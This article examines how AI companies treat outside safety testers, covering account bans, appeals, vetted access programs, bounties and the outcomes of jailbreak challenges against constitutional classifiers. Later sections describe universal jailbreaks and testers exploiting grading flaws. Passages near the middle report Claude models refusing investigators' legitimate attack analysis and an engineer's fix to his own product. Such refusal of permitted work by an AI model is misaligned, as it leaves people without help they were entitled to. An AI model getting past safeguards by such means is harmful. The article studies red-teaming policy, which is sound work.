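The artist Reid Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times over his findings on "visual plagiarism", which cost him almost $300. He said the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney didn't refund suspended users and blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to start again.

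In *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement to the US Copyright Office, online safety researcher Tim Boucher says he found that a major image generator would reliably produce nude images of people without their consent. The company, which he doesn't name, had no bug bounty, disclosure program or private channel for reports, so he published his findings. Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the problem and wrote about it. The company immediately suspended Boucher's account, without an explanation or any chance to appeal. A second journalist then found that the flaw was still there.

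The best-known recent case is log4j's, though he was using Codex on his own Samsung television, not testing an AI model. He lost about $500 in credit when OpenAI banned him on October 23, 2026, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI restored his account on November 3, with an email that said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and promised him uninterrupted use. The email didn't mention reverse engineering or any change in policy, so the next person who is banned can cite little from it.

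*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* found reports of Codex bans dating back to October 12. It also found reports of refusals from Claude users, but none of bans. Cornelißen points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially prohibits reverse engineering. At least some people seem to have lost their accounts over something the rules allowed.

Southen, Boucher and log4j all lost their accounts soon after publicity. Southen had just posted his results, a journalist had just written about Boucher's, and log4j had described his work on television two days earlier. Staff may have seen the publicity and looked up the accounts, or the testers may have used their accounts heavily just before publication and triggered automated systems. Publicity seems the likelier cause in Boucher's case, because the company left him alone for two weeks and acted once the article appeared.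 The pattern may also reflect which cases become known, since testers who never publish are less likely to tell the press about a ban.

### Why companies ban first and ask later

Companies have good reasons to suspend accounts quickly. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that she was in immediate danger. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first heard about the situation. A California judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A company that leaves a dangerous account open while it investigates can end up in court, and a researcher who lost a $20 subscription is much less likely to sue.

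Organized abusers also use many accounts at once. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scams, hacking and covert influence campaigns. If a company warned such a group and waited a week for a reply, the group could finish its work or move it elsewhere. Companies also have reason to keep ban notices vague, because attackers could learn from a detailed notice which behavior to hide.

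A company also can't take people at their word when they say they're researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of accounts that it tied to a pro-Russian operation involving a supposed think tank that used real researchers' names (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). Genuine researchers can also do dangerous work. Anthropic has said that it blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*).

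These arguments strongly support suspending accounts quickly, but they give much weaker support for keeping an account closed once the user has explained herself. A company can easily reverse a mistaken suspension but often can't undo the harm from an account it left open, so suspending first makes sense if somebody then reviews the case properly.

### What an appeal can do

OpenAI asks banned users to appeal through a link in the notice or a web form, and to supply their account numbers and any relevant context. Anthropic's users must log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*. People with consumer accounts can still export their data, which helps a tester whose records are in her chat history. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Google has an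 appeal form for at least one product, its coding tool Antigravity. A user wrote in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that Google had told him to expect his account back within 72 hours of appealing, but that he was still waiting after 90.

It's harder to find out how carefully anyone reads the appeals. In June 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that a bug had wrongly suspended accounts and began restoring them, according to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*. One user who got a ban email on June 5 believed he was part of the same wave, and he had already appealed and received an automated rejection. In *Account Deactivated*, support suggested that he submit a "reappeal" and said it couldn't give a timeline. If he was right about the cause, the appeal failed to catch an error that OpenAI admitted. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*,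 support told another user that OpenAI might have processed his appeal before the fix.

Anthropic (2025) reported granting about 4% of appeals against bans in the second half of 2024 (1,500 out of 36,000). It later reported rates of about 3% for the second half of 2025 (1,700 out of 52,000) and about 11% for the first half of 2026 (42,000 out of 398,000). Bans meanwhile rose almost eightfold in six months, from 1.45 million to 11.4 million.

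Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have got better at admitting them. We can't tell which from the totals, because only about 3% or 4% of banned accounts lead to an appeal. The rest presumably belong to both spammers who don't bother and honest users who give up.

The reports also don't include how many suspended accounts belonged to people testing the models, and no AI company is known to publish that number. A company might not know it, but could estimate it by asking on its appeal form whether the account was used for research.

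OpenAI invites an appeal from anyone who believes it deactivated their account "in error". The recruiter and the app developer could deny what OpenAI accused them of, but a jailbreak tester who honestly explains what she did confirms the violation. Her explanation helps only if the reviewer is free to treat good-faith research as an excuse, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's appeal instructions mention research.

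No company is known to have a policy of reinstating accounts because they were used for research. OpenAI restored log4j's account after an online outcry, because it decided the ban was a mistake. Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source programmer, had attacked AI companies' safety policies on October 26, and Tarun Gogineni replied to him that the blocks were "mostly accidental." A tester with no following might have waited longer than 11 days. The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose would commit companies to reinstating good-faith researchers, even if no prominent person complained.

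### Does fear change what people test?

Longpre and colleagues grouped other researchers' accounts into six themes, three of which concern fear or caution. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first testers, because a ban would also end their other work on the same account. Others shared findings only with close contacts, which meant fewer people could check the results or learn about the flaw. Some chose safer subjects, such as harmless text prompts, instead of offensive images or agents that use tools.

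The remaining themes describe other obstacles. Company access programs seemed to favor people with connections, and norms were so unclear that researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing. Researchers also had to choose between popular closed products and open models they could examine in depth. With a closed product, it can be hard to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter stopped it.

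These themes come from informal conversations among people who do this work, many of whom wanted companies to adopt a safe harbor. They help explain how a ban might change someone's behavior, but they don't show how often it does.

The best numbers come from conventional software security. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies. In one, four established security researchers, two of them professors and two independent, asked 75 makers of consumer software and devices for permission to test a product. Fifteen companies agreed, five refused, and the rest never answered or never reached a decision. Among the companies that could fairly be compared, the professors got permission from 13 of 33 and the independent researchers from 2 of 20.

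Most of the companies that gave permission wanted advance warning of any findings, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Two researchers who had been willing to help with the study withdrew because they feared retaliation from companies.

For the other study, researchers emailed 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about security flaws, and got usable answers from 110. About half had feared legal action over their research, and roughly a quarter of the whole sample had changed or dropped a project because of that fear. Some of the same people were among the 22% who had received a legal threat, but only two respondents had been sued. Instead of publishing, one respondent destroyed his notes and another "sat on a vuln for a decade". Several others released their findings anonymously.

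The survey also asked whether people had ever avoided a target for reasons such as legal worries, lack of data or lack of time. About 38% agreed that legal worries had put them off. Strong agreement was 1.5 times as common for legal worries as for the other reasons, but many people strongly disagreed, so the law seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others. The answers weren't entirely consistent, since a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said legal concerns had kept them from a target.

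Only 8% of the people invited ended up in the sample, and those who had received threats were probably keener to answer, which would make the problem look bigger than it was. But the team recruited from lists of active researchers, so it missed anyone who had been scared into quitting. It's hard to say which bias was larger.

It's also unclear how well the results apply to AI. The survey was about lawsuits, and it predates the Justice Department's 2022 promise not to charge good-faith researchers. Losing an account is less frightening than a lawsuit but far more likely. Chatbot testers also depend on the company for every prompt they run, unlike someone testing a printer she owns.

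Interviews with security researchers are consistent with the survey. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that some went through intermediaries or never disclosed their findings publicly. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park has been looking for people to interview about both good and bad experiences under US and British law, which could correct for bad experiences tending to get more attention.

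Boucher's statement is the clearest first-hand account of an AI tester being deterred. He wrote that he couldn't check whether the company had fixed the flaw, because he thought opening a second account might violate the DMCA, and that he was "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests on any platform. The legal fear that stopped him was probably exaggerated, since the Copyright Office later concluded that opening a new account after a ban generally isn't circumvention. He was writing in support of a legal exemption, so he had a reason to stress the deterrent effect, though the suspension and the unfixed flaw would have discouraged many people anyway.

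Some people respond to the risk by changing tools. Koebler found that people who reverse-engineer their own devices were moving to models they could run at home. Hugging Face also switched to a model on its own machines after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. According to 凤凰网, its investigators first tried Claude models, which often refused to analyze the attack because they treated the evidence as an attack. The investigators then used an open model, GLM-5.2, to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 actions.

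Switching to a downloaded model works well for someone who only needs a model as a tool, but it's a poor substitute when the original model is what they want to test. A researcher who gives up on ChatGPT and tests a downloaded model learns nothing about the filters OpenAI runs around its own models, or whether those filters protect ChatGPT users.

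## How does vetted access work, and whom does it exclude?

A researcher who keeps triggering a company's filters can sometimes apply for permission instead of switching to another model. OpenAI admits in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in July, that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and may flag valuable defensive work. It says this is why it is expanding its trusted access programs. When an account looks risky, OpenAI may prompt the user to apply to one.

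Some vetted programs invite people to attack the AI model itself. Others let approved users use the model for security work on other software, with fewer refusals. Anthropic loosens only its hacking safeguards for the people it approves, so a tester approved to analyze malware could still lose her account for testing how Claude handles questions about toxins.

### An invitation to break the model

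OpenAI has run bounties for biology jailbreaks since July 2025. The first round, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI set ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

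Applicants had 12 days to send their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI wanted experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. It also invited people from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers", without explaining how someone gets on the list. Successful applicants signed a nondisclosure agreement and joined a separate testing platform. They also needed an existing ChatGPT account, which presumably ruled out anyone OpenAI had already banned for testing.

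The later rounds, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), kept most of these terms. From the second round on, the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation, so testers had to get past the filters around the model as well as the model's own refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top prize.

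| Round | Model | Questions | Top prize | Time to apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | 12 days |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | 3 weeks |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | 2 months |
| July 2026 onward | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | No deadline |

In the April 2026 round, OpenAI told applicants that it might accept them later if it didn't at first, and that they needn't reapply. This saves them some paperwork, but an applicant can wait for months without learning that they have been rejected.

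The nondisclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret is reasonable because they could help someone make a weapon. But the agreement also covers messages between OpenAI and the tester, so a tester who thinks OpenAI dismissed a serious finding can't publish the exchange.

OpenAI didn't report in any of the later announcements whether anyone had won an earlier round, so the public can't tell whether the safeguards held. The larger prize might mean that nobody had won, or that somebody had and OpenAI wanted more such reports.

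More is known about the testing OpenAI commissions from experts. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, 16 researchers with PhDs spent 40 hours testing it and found seven universal exploits, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's network of outside red teamers submitted another 110 attacks, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds.

Four private organizations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI says that before the launch it mitigated everything they found, but it doesn't say how much they found. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI published that result and said the institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks. So a company will sometimes publish unfavorable results from vetted testers, but it chooses how much detail to give.

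### A passport and a hardware key

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analyzing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access covers writing attack code and breaking into systems with their owners' authorization. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

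An independent bug hunter needs a paid plan or an account with billing set up. She signs in to Anthropic's verification portal, chooses to apply as an individual and shows a government photo ID. Anthropic accepts original passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries, but refuses photocopies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper IDs. If the check fails, she can try again with a better photo or another document. After the ID check, she describes her security work and accepts the terms.

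Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, though another, undated version of the same page lists seven business days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security site, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but Anthropic says high demand is currently slowing those reviews.

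Program participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. At first, Anthropic excluded organizations that had arranged for it to keep no data, according to its *Cyber Use Case*. It now makes an exception for internal work by organizations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. An individual is unlikely to have such an exemption, so a tester who has promised a client confidentiality may be unable to join without breaking that promise.

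Anthropic doesn't publish a list of grounds for refusal. Its advice on evidence suggests some likely ones, such as a broken link, a document in a different name from the applicant's, or a LinkedIn profile as the only proof. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days.

OpenAI calls its equivalent Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attacks, and individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and register a hardware security key, a small physical device used for signing in. They must also turn on a stricter security setting that disables passwords and ordinary account recovery. OpenAI checks their identity only after these steps. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government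 ID and the kind of customer screening that banks do.

The security rules make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but a user who loses every sign-in device and recovery key may never get back in.

A refusal from OpenAI is harder to deal with than one from Anthropic. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Applicants can try again only if the verification page offers another attempt. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the people affected. It apologized but made them reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

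Individuals who are approved still get less from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI says Blue doesn't loosen the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Anthropic includes Claude Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier.

Organizations that join Daybreak take on legal duties too. Under the contract that OpenAI publishes, false or outdated information on the application form is a material breach. If someone misuses the organization's access and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the organization must pay those damages, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. OpenAI can end the access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

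Project Glasswing began with a selected group of organizations. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, that would use the company's unreleased Mythos Preview model to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations that it didn't name. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate program.

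In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organizations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reported that BT was the first British company to say publicly that it had joined. *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that a few unidentified Indian organizations had joined. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into Specialized Access.

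By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That's a strong result for a small, selected group, although the flaws were in ordinary software, not AI models. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 organizations had access at the time.

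### Why check people first?

The best argument for vetting is that a company can show much more to testers it trusts. The four organizations that tested GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors replies and see in real time how OpenAI's classifiers labeled each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute also got the exact wording of the internal policy. OpenAI says this let testers probe weak points far more systematically than the ordinary product would have allowed. It would be unwise to give strangers the same access, because an attacker could use it to keep adjusting a prompt until nothing flagged it.

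Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. A universal jailbreak that gets five biology answers out of a model will probably get others. The institute's jailbreaks appeared to leave GPT-5.6's hacking ability intact, so a criminal who got hold of one could have used it immediately. A company can keep such findings secret more easily with a known group under contract than with an open forum, at least until it has a fix.

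A company can also hold an identified tester to account. It knows whom to sue if a prompt leaks, and it can check its records if an approved user turns out to be attacking hospitals. Governments seem to accept this reasoning. During the export-control dispute of June 2026, US officials restored trusted defenders' access to one Anthropic model while the public version stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

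Some attackers pose as testers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had got Claude to help with a hacking campaign partly by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm.

That is a good reason not to believe what someone types into a chatbot, but a weaker reason to rely on identity documents, because a state can issue real passports and register a real company. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certifications, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements would probably deter a lone criminal, but an intelligence agency could meet them with some patience.

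Checking someone's identity once also doesn't show what they do afterwards. When OpenAI introduced an ID check for organizations in April 2025, the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it verified organizations but not their individual users, and that the threats called for profiling users too. Both companies now combine identity checks with monitoring. OpenAI doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

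### Who doesn't get in?

Longpre and colleagues heard that people without the right connections may have a harder time getting access, and OpenAI's list of trusted biology testers could easily favor people the company already knows. OpenAI says it prefers organizations it has worked with over many launches because they already know its systems, which is a sensible reason. But a team that has attacked the same safeguards for years may keep looking in the same places, and a company that works only with familiar teams won't find out what others would have tried.

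Access also depends on nationality and residence. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI is taking additional steps to restrict access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. People there can have honest reasons to test a model, such as checking whether it refuses dangerous requests in their own language. But an honest researcher and a government hacker in the same country may have similar documents, so the company can't easily tell them apart. That's a fair reason to withhold help with attack code, but not to ignore a report the researcher sends in anyway.

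Vetting also excludes people without acceptable ID. A refugee with a temporary paper ID would fail Anthropic's check, and so would someone whose only ID is on their phone. Teenagers can't join Daybreak, however skilled they are.

Pseudonymous testers can keep their alias in public, but they have to give the company their legal name. Anthropic advises applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the name it is verifying. A tester with a ten-year reputation under an alias may have to connect the alias to her passport before the company will consider that reputation. She might reasonably refuse, especially if she has criticized the company or fears her own government. Anthropic's limits on sharing identity data wouldn't protect her from a court order.

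Independent researchers cannot join the higher tiers at either company, whatever their skills, so they have to join an organization to test offensive techniques with these models. OpenAI's program for sensitive biology research is also open only to organizations. The companies have some reason for this, because an employer can supervise its staff, check their backgrounds and pay damages.

OpenAI has made some effort to reach defenders with fewer resources. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a pilot that offers both access and training to state, local, tribal and territorial defenders in the United States. The pilot helps small public bodies but not individuals or people in other countries.

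Some people who meet every published requirement still don't get in. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, a user of OpenAI's forum said they worked in security for a very large company. They reported passing the ID check and then getting a message that OpenAI couldn't verify them or that their account was ineligible.

Anthropic had approved the same person immediately, according to the forum post. OpenAI's support staff replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals, although the verification page displayed a prompt to retry. A colleague got through verification after a few tries on different devices, so the cause may well have been a software fault. This is only one user's account, but it shows how little an applicant can do when nobody can explain a refusal.

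The most fundamental objection is that vetted testers depend on the company they are testing. In the bio bounties, OpenAI chooses the testers, sets the questions, decides whether a partial success earns anything, controls what anyone may publish and picks the product to be tested. The April 2026 round covered GPT-5.5 only in the Codex desktop app, so finding no flaws there wouldn't have shown that the same model was safe in ChatGPT. Testers who want to be invited to the next round also have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

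Companies could answer much of this without publishing anything dangerous. They could report how many people applied, how many were admitted and how many succeeded, and let testers criticize the process provided the testers keep the prompts secret. A government body like the UK AI Security Institute is in a stronger position than a freelancer because it doesn't depend on the company's fees, but it still needs the company's cooperation to see the system's internals.

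### An invented example: 10,000 applicants

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to publish how many honest applicants it rejects, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program, 1% are malicious, and the screening rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

Vetting rejects 95 of the 100 attackers and admits the other 5. It also rejects 990 of the 9,900 honest applicants, so about 91% of the 1,085 rejections are mistakes.

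The screening still works in one sense, because only about 1 in 1,800 of the people admitted is an attacker. But most rejections are mistakes. Attackers are so rare that even a modest error rate among honest applicants produces far more rejections than there are attackers. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Attackers admitted | Honest people rejected | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
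| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 5 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.1% of applicants are malicious | 0 or 1 | 999 | 99% |
| 10% of applicants are malicious | 50 | 900 | 49% |
| Screening wrongly rejects only 2% | 5 | 198 | 68% |
| Screening catches only 50% of attackers | 50 | 990 | 95% |
| Stricter screening: catches 99%, wrongly rejects 30% | 1 | 2,970 | 97% |
| Everyone rejected applies once more | About 10 | 99 | 52% |

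In the starting case, the program turns away about ten honest people for each attacker it stops. That is easy to justify if an attacker could use the access to make a biological weapon, but hard to justify if the access would only save him an afternoon. The ratio rises quickly as screening gets stricter. Moving from the starting case to the strict one keeps out four more attackers and 1,980 more honest people, or 495 for each additional attacker.

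In the table, letting people reapply cuts the number of honest people rejected by 90% and admits only about five more attackers. This result depends on each attempt being independent of the earlier ones. That is reasonable if the problem was a blurry photo, but not if it was a missing passport, and someone whose country is excluded will fail every time. The attackers who get in are likely to be the best prepared, and so probably the most dangerous.

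The example also leaves out monitoring after admission, which might catch some of the five attackers and would then let a company screen less strictly at the start. It doesn't count honest people who read the requirements and never apply.

### What a rejected attacker loses

An attacker rejected by a program loses only the advantage its model has over what he can get elsewhere. For hacking, he can download a copy of an open model with its safeguards removed. Rejection slows him down if the restricted model is much better, but mostly just inconveniences him if the two are close.

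In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, keeping attackers out gives defenders some months to repair their software, which could be very valuable as long as enough defenders get access.

Honest people can switch to open models too. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how a product engineer asked Claude to look for security holes in his own product. Claude found one but was then blocked from helping him further. He objected to handing over his ID, waiting for approval and giving up control of his data, so he used an open model, GLM 5.3, to confirm the problem and fix it. He argues that criminals never ask for approval, and the rules do put no burden on a criminal who already uses an open model. But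 he overstates his case in concluding that Anthropic has made the world less safe, because some criminals would presumably prefer the stronger model if they could get it.

The bio bounty is different because the model under test is already on sale. An attacker whom OpenAI rejects loses a chance at $50,000, but he can still open an ordinary account and try to jailbreak GPT-5.6, ignoring OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing. An honest biologist who is rejected would have to break that ban to run the same tests, so rejection is more likely to stop her than the attacker.

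## What do open and anonymous testing contribute, and what do they cost?

If a vetted program rejects a tester, or she won't show her passport, she can still open an ordinary account and test under an alias. The company hasn't agreed to this testing, and she decides what to publish. Open contests are a compromise in which the company permits testing in advance but doesn't choose who takes part.

### Why testers hide their names

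Many testers fear a lawsuit or a ban. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed software researchers, several of whom had released findings anonymously for that reason. Such lawsuits still happen. Chawake (2026) reports in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a researcher faced a suit in July 2026 for allegedly stealing trade secrets, and that a judge ordered a published iPhone exploit taken offline.

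An alias is fairly weak protection against a determined company. Microsoft sued ten people without knowing who they were and named four of them about two months later. An AI company starts with even more information about its own users, because it has their prompts and usually an email address and payment details.

An alias protects testers better against people who can't see those records. A tester's employer may be one of the AI company's customers and might object to the publicity. Someone who tests whether a chatbot repeats her government's propaganda may have more to fear from the government than from the chatbot's maker. People who write about sexual deepfakes can attract abuse from people who make them.

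Others use handles mostly out of habit. Hackers did so long before chatbots existed, and a tester who learned from them may never have thought of using her legal name.

### How an alias can earn trust

A company can judge an anonymous report only by its evidence. This works well for jailbreaks, because the company can run the prompt and see what happens without knowing who sent it. The sender's identity matters more when the evidence is incomplete, for instance when she says she has deleted the data she found, or has a jailbreak she won't show to anyone.

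A lasting pseudonym helps with those claims because other people can check whether its owner's earlier claims were true. The owner also has a reputation to lose. HackerOne gives each handle a public reputation score based on how companies judged its reports, so a tester who starts lying under an established handle risks losing a reputation that took years to build. The protection isn't perfect, since several people can share an alias and its owner can sell or abandon it.

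Testers can also be vetted by other testers instead of by the company whose system they test. BT6, a group of 28 hackers, admits people based on skill and integrity, according to *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview with two of the group's leaders. The public still has to trust the group's judgment.

### Pliny the Liberator

One of those leaders, Pliny the Liberator, is probably the best-known pseudonymous tester of AI models. The podcast altered his voice to protect his identity. He usually publishes his jailbreaks immediately. OpenAI introduced its model GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and he posted a working jailbreak by 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024).

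His reasons, he said in that interview, were that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, enjoys beating a company's much larger team, thinks filters are mostly futile, and wants people to know what models can really do. He also called public red teaming a service to the companies. He has a motive to believe this because he enjoys the work, but that doesn't make him wrong.

A day after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, he posted that he had got them to help with drugs, weapons and malware. OpenAI was running a $500,000 red teaming challenge at the time, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), so he had a legitimate place to report his findings. But anyone could download the models, and OpenAI couldn't patch the copies people already had, so waiting to publish would have protected users less than it would with a model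 that runs only on the company's servers.

In July 2026 he departed from his usual practice and said he was withholding a universal jailbreak so that companies could respond. Outsiders can't check an unpublished jailbreak, so they had to judge his claim largely by his reputation. That reputation gave them a reason to take him seriously, although Anthropic had disputed another of his claims the month before.

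Pliny said in June that he had "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and he released screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the output didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already publicly available. It also said that he had talked the model past its own refusals but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, which might explain the output from elsewhere. Both accounts could be largely true, because Pliny counts any forbidden output as a success, while Anthropic counts only help with serious harm.

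Companies have otherwise treated him rather gently. By the 2024 interview he had received many warnings but no bans, and he said the AI companies that contacted him were "quite impressed". He was also doing paid contract work that included some red teaming. Reid Southen, who used his own name, lost his Midjourney account three times. A large following probably helps a tester more than using a real name does, though two people are too few to compare companies' policies.

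AI researchers also cite Pliny much as they would any other author. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) cite "Pliny, 2025" for a well-known universal jailbreak, and report that this jailbreak wasn't among the attacks that worked against their new safeguard.

### An invited round and an open one

That safeguard was Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic tested an early version with invited people and a later one with the public, so this is one of the few cases where anyone can compare the two approaches.

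For the invited round, 800 people applied through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of them based on experience, available time and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The testers had to find one method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered.

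The public trial ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

| | Invited bounty | Public trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Two months | One week |
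| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Answered every question | Nobody | 4 entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Paid out | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so their results don't show that the public found in a week what hand-picked testers missed in two months. The invited testers faced a prototype so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. By the time of the public trial, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, which presumably made it easier to get past.

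The questions and feedback also differed. Public participants got an automated grade showing whether an answer was detailed enough to pass, so they could adjust and try again. For most of the program, invited testers could resubmit a report once. Anthropic points out that a real criminal would get no such help and could judge an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the trial, though in normal use it could patch them or investigate the most persistent accounts.

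Even if the systems had been identical, the difference between finding no universal jailbreaks and finding one would mean little. If testers found one per 3,700 hours on average, as the public did, and each discovery were independent of the others, they would have about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The number of participants is also uncertain. Anthropic reports that 339 people attempted the challenge and that 339 passed the first question, so its count of attempts apparently excludes anyone who failed that question.

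The invited testers also had some success. In nine of their 113 reports, they got answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would have given. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also have exposed gaps. His criticism of the headline result is fair, but the paper reports the partial successes, and most of the $95,000 went to people who achieved them.

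Many of the higher-scoring reports exploited the way Anthropic graded answers more than they defeated the filters. This can happen in any paid program, because people work toward whatever earns the money. One report that first looked like a universal jailbreak depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the system. That was useful to know, but it wasn't what Anthropic had asked for.

Pliny entered the public trial and gave a less flattering account of it on the podcast. He said he got about four levels in before a fault in the website let him reach the final message by submitting the same answer repeatedly. Anthropic fixed the fault, said nobody had won yet and sent him back to the beginning. He then asked whether the company would release the attacks that unpaid volunteers were submitting. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day but didn't agree to release the data, and he dropped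 out. He also thought the grader wrongly passed and wrongly failed many submissions. Anthropic's review found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

One of the most experienced jailbreakers in the world joined because the testing was open, then left because of its terms. He would presumably have left sooner if he had been invited under a nondisclosure agreement.

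### What newer rounds found

Anthropic has since replaced both systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports several later rounds of paid testing. A flaw counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Testers found 13 such flaws in the previous generation of classifiers over 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. Four of those were universal, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. This is a good reason not to read too much into the empty result from the first invited round, since testers in a bounty program could find universal jailbreaks once the filter had to be usable by ordinary customers.

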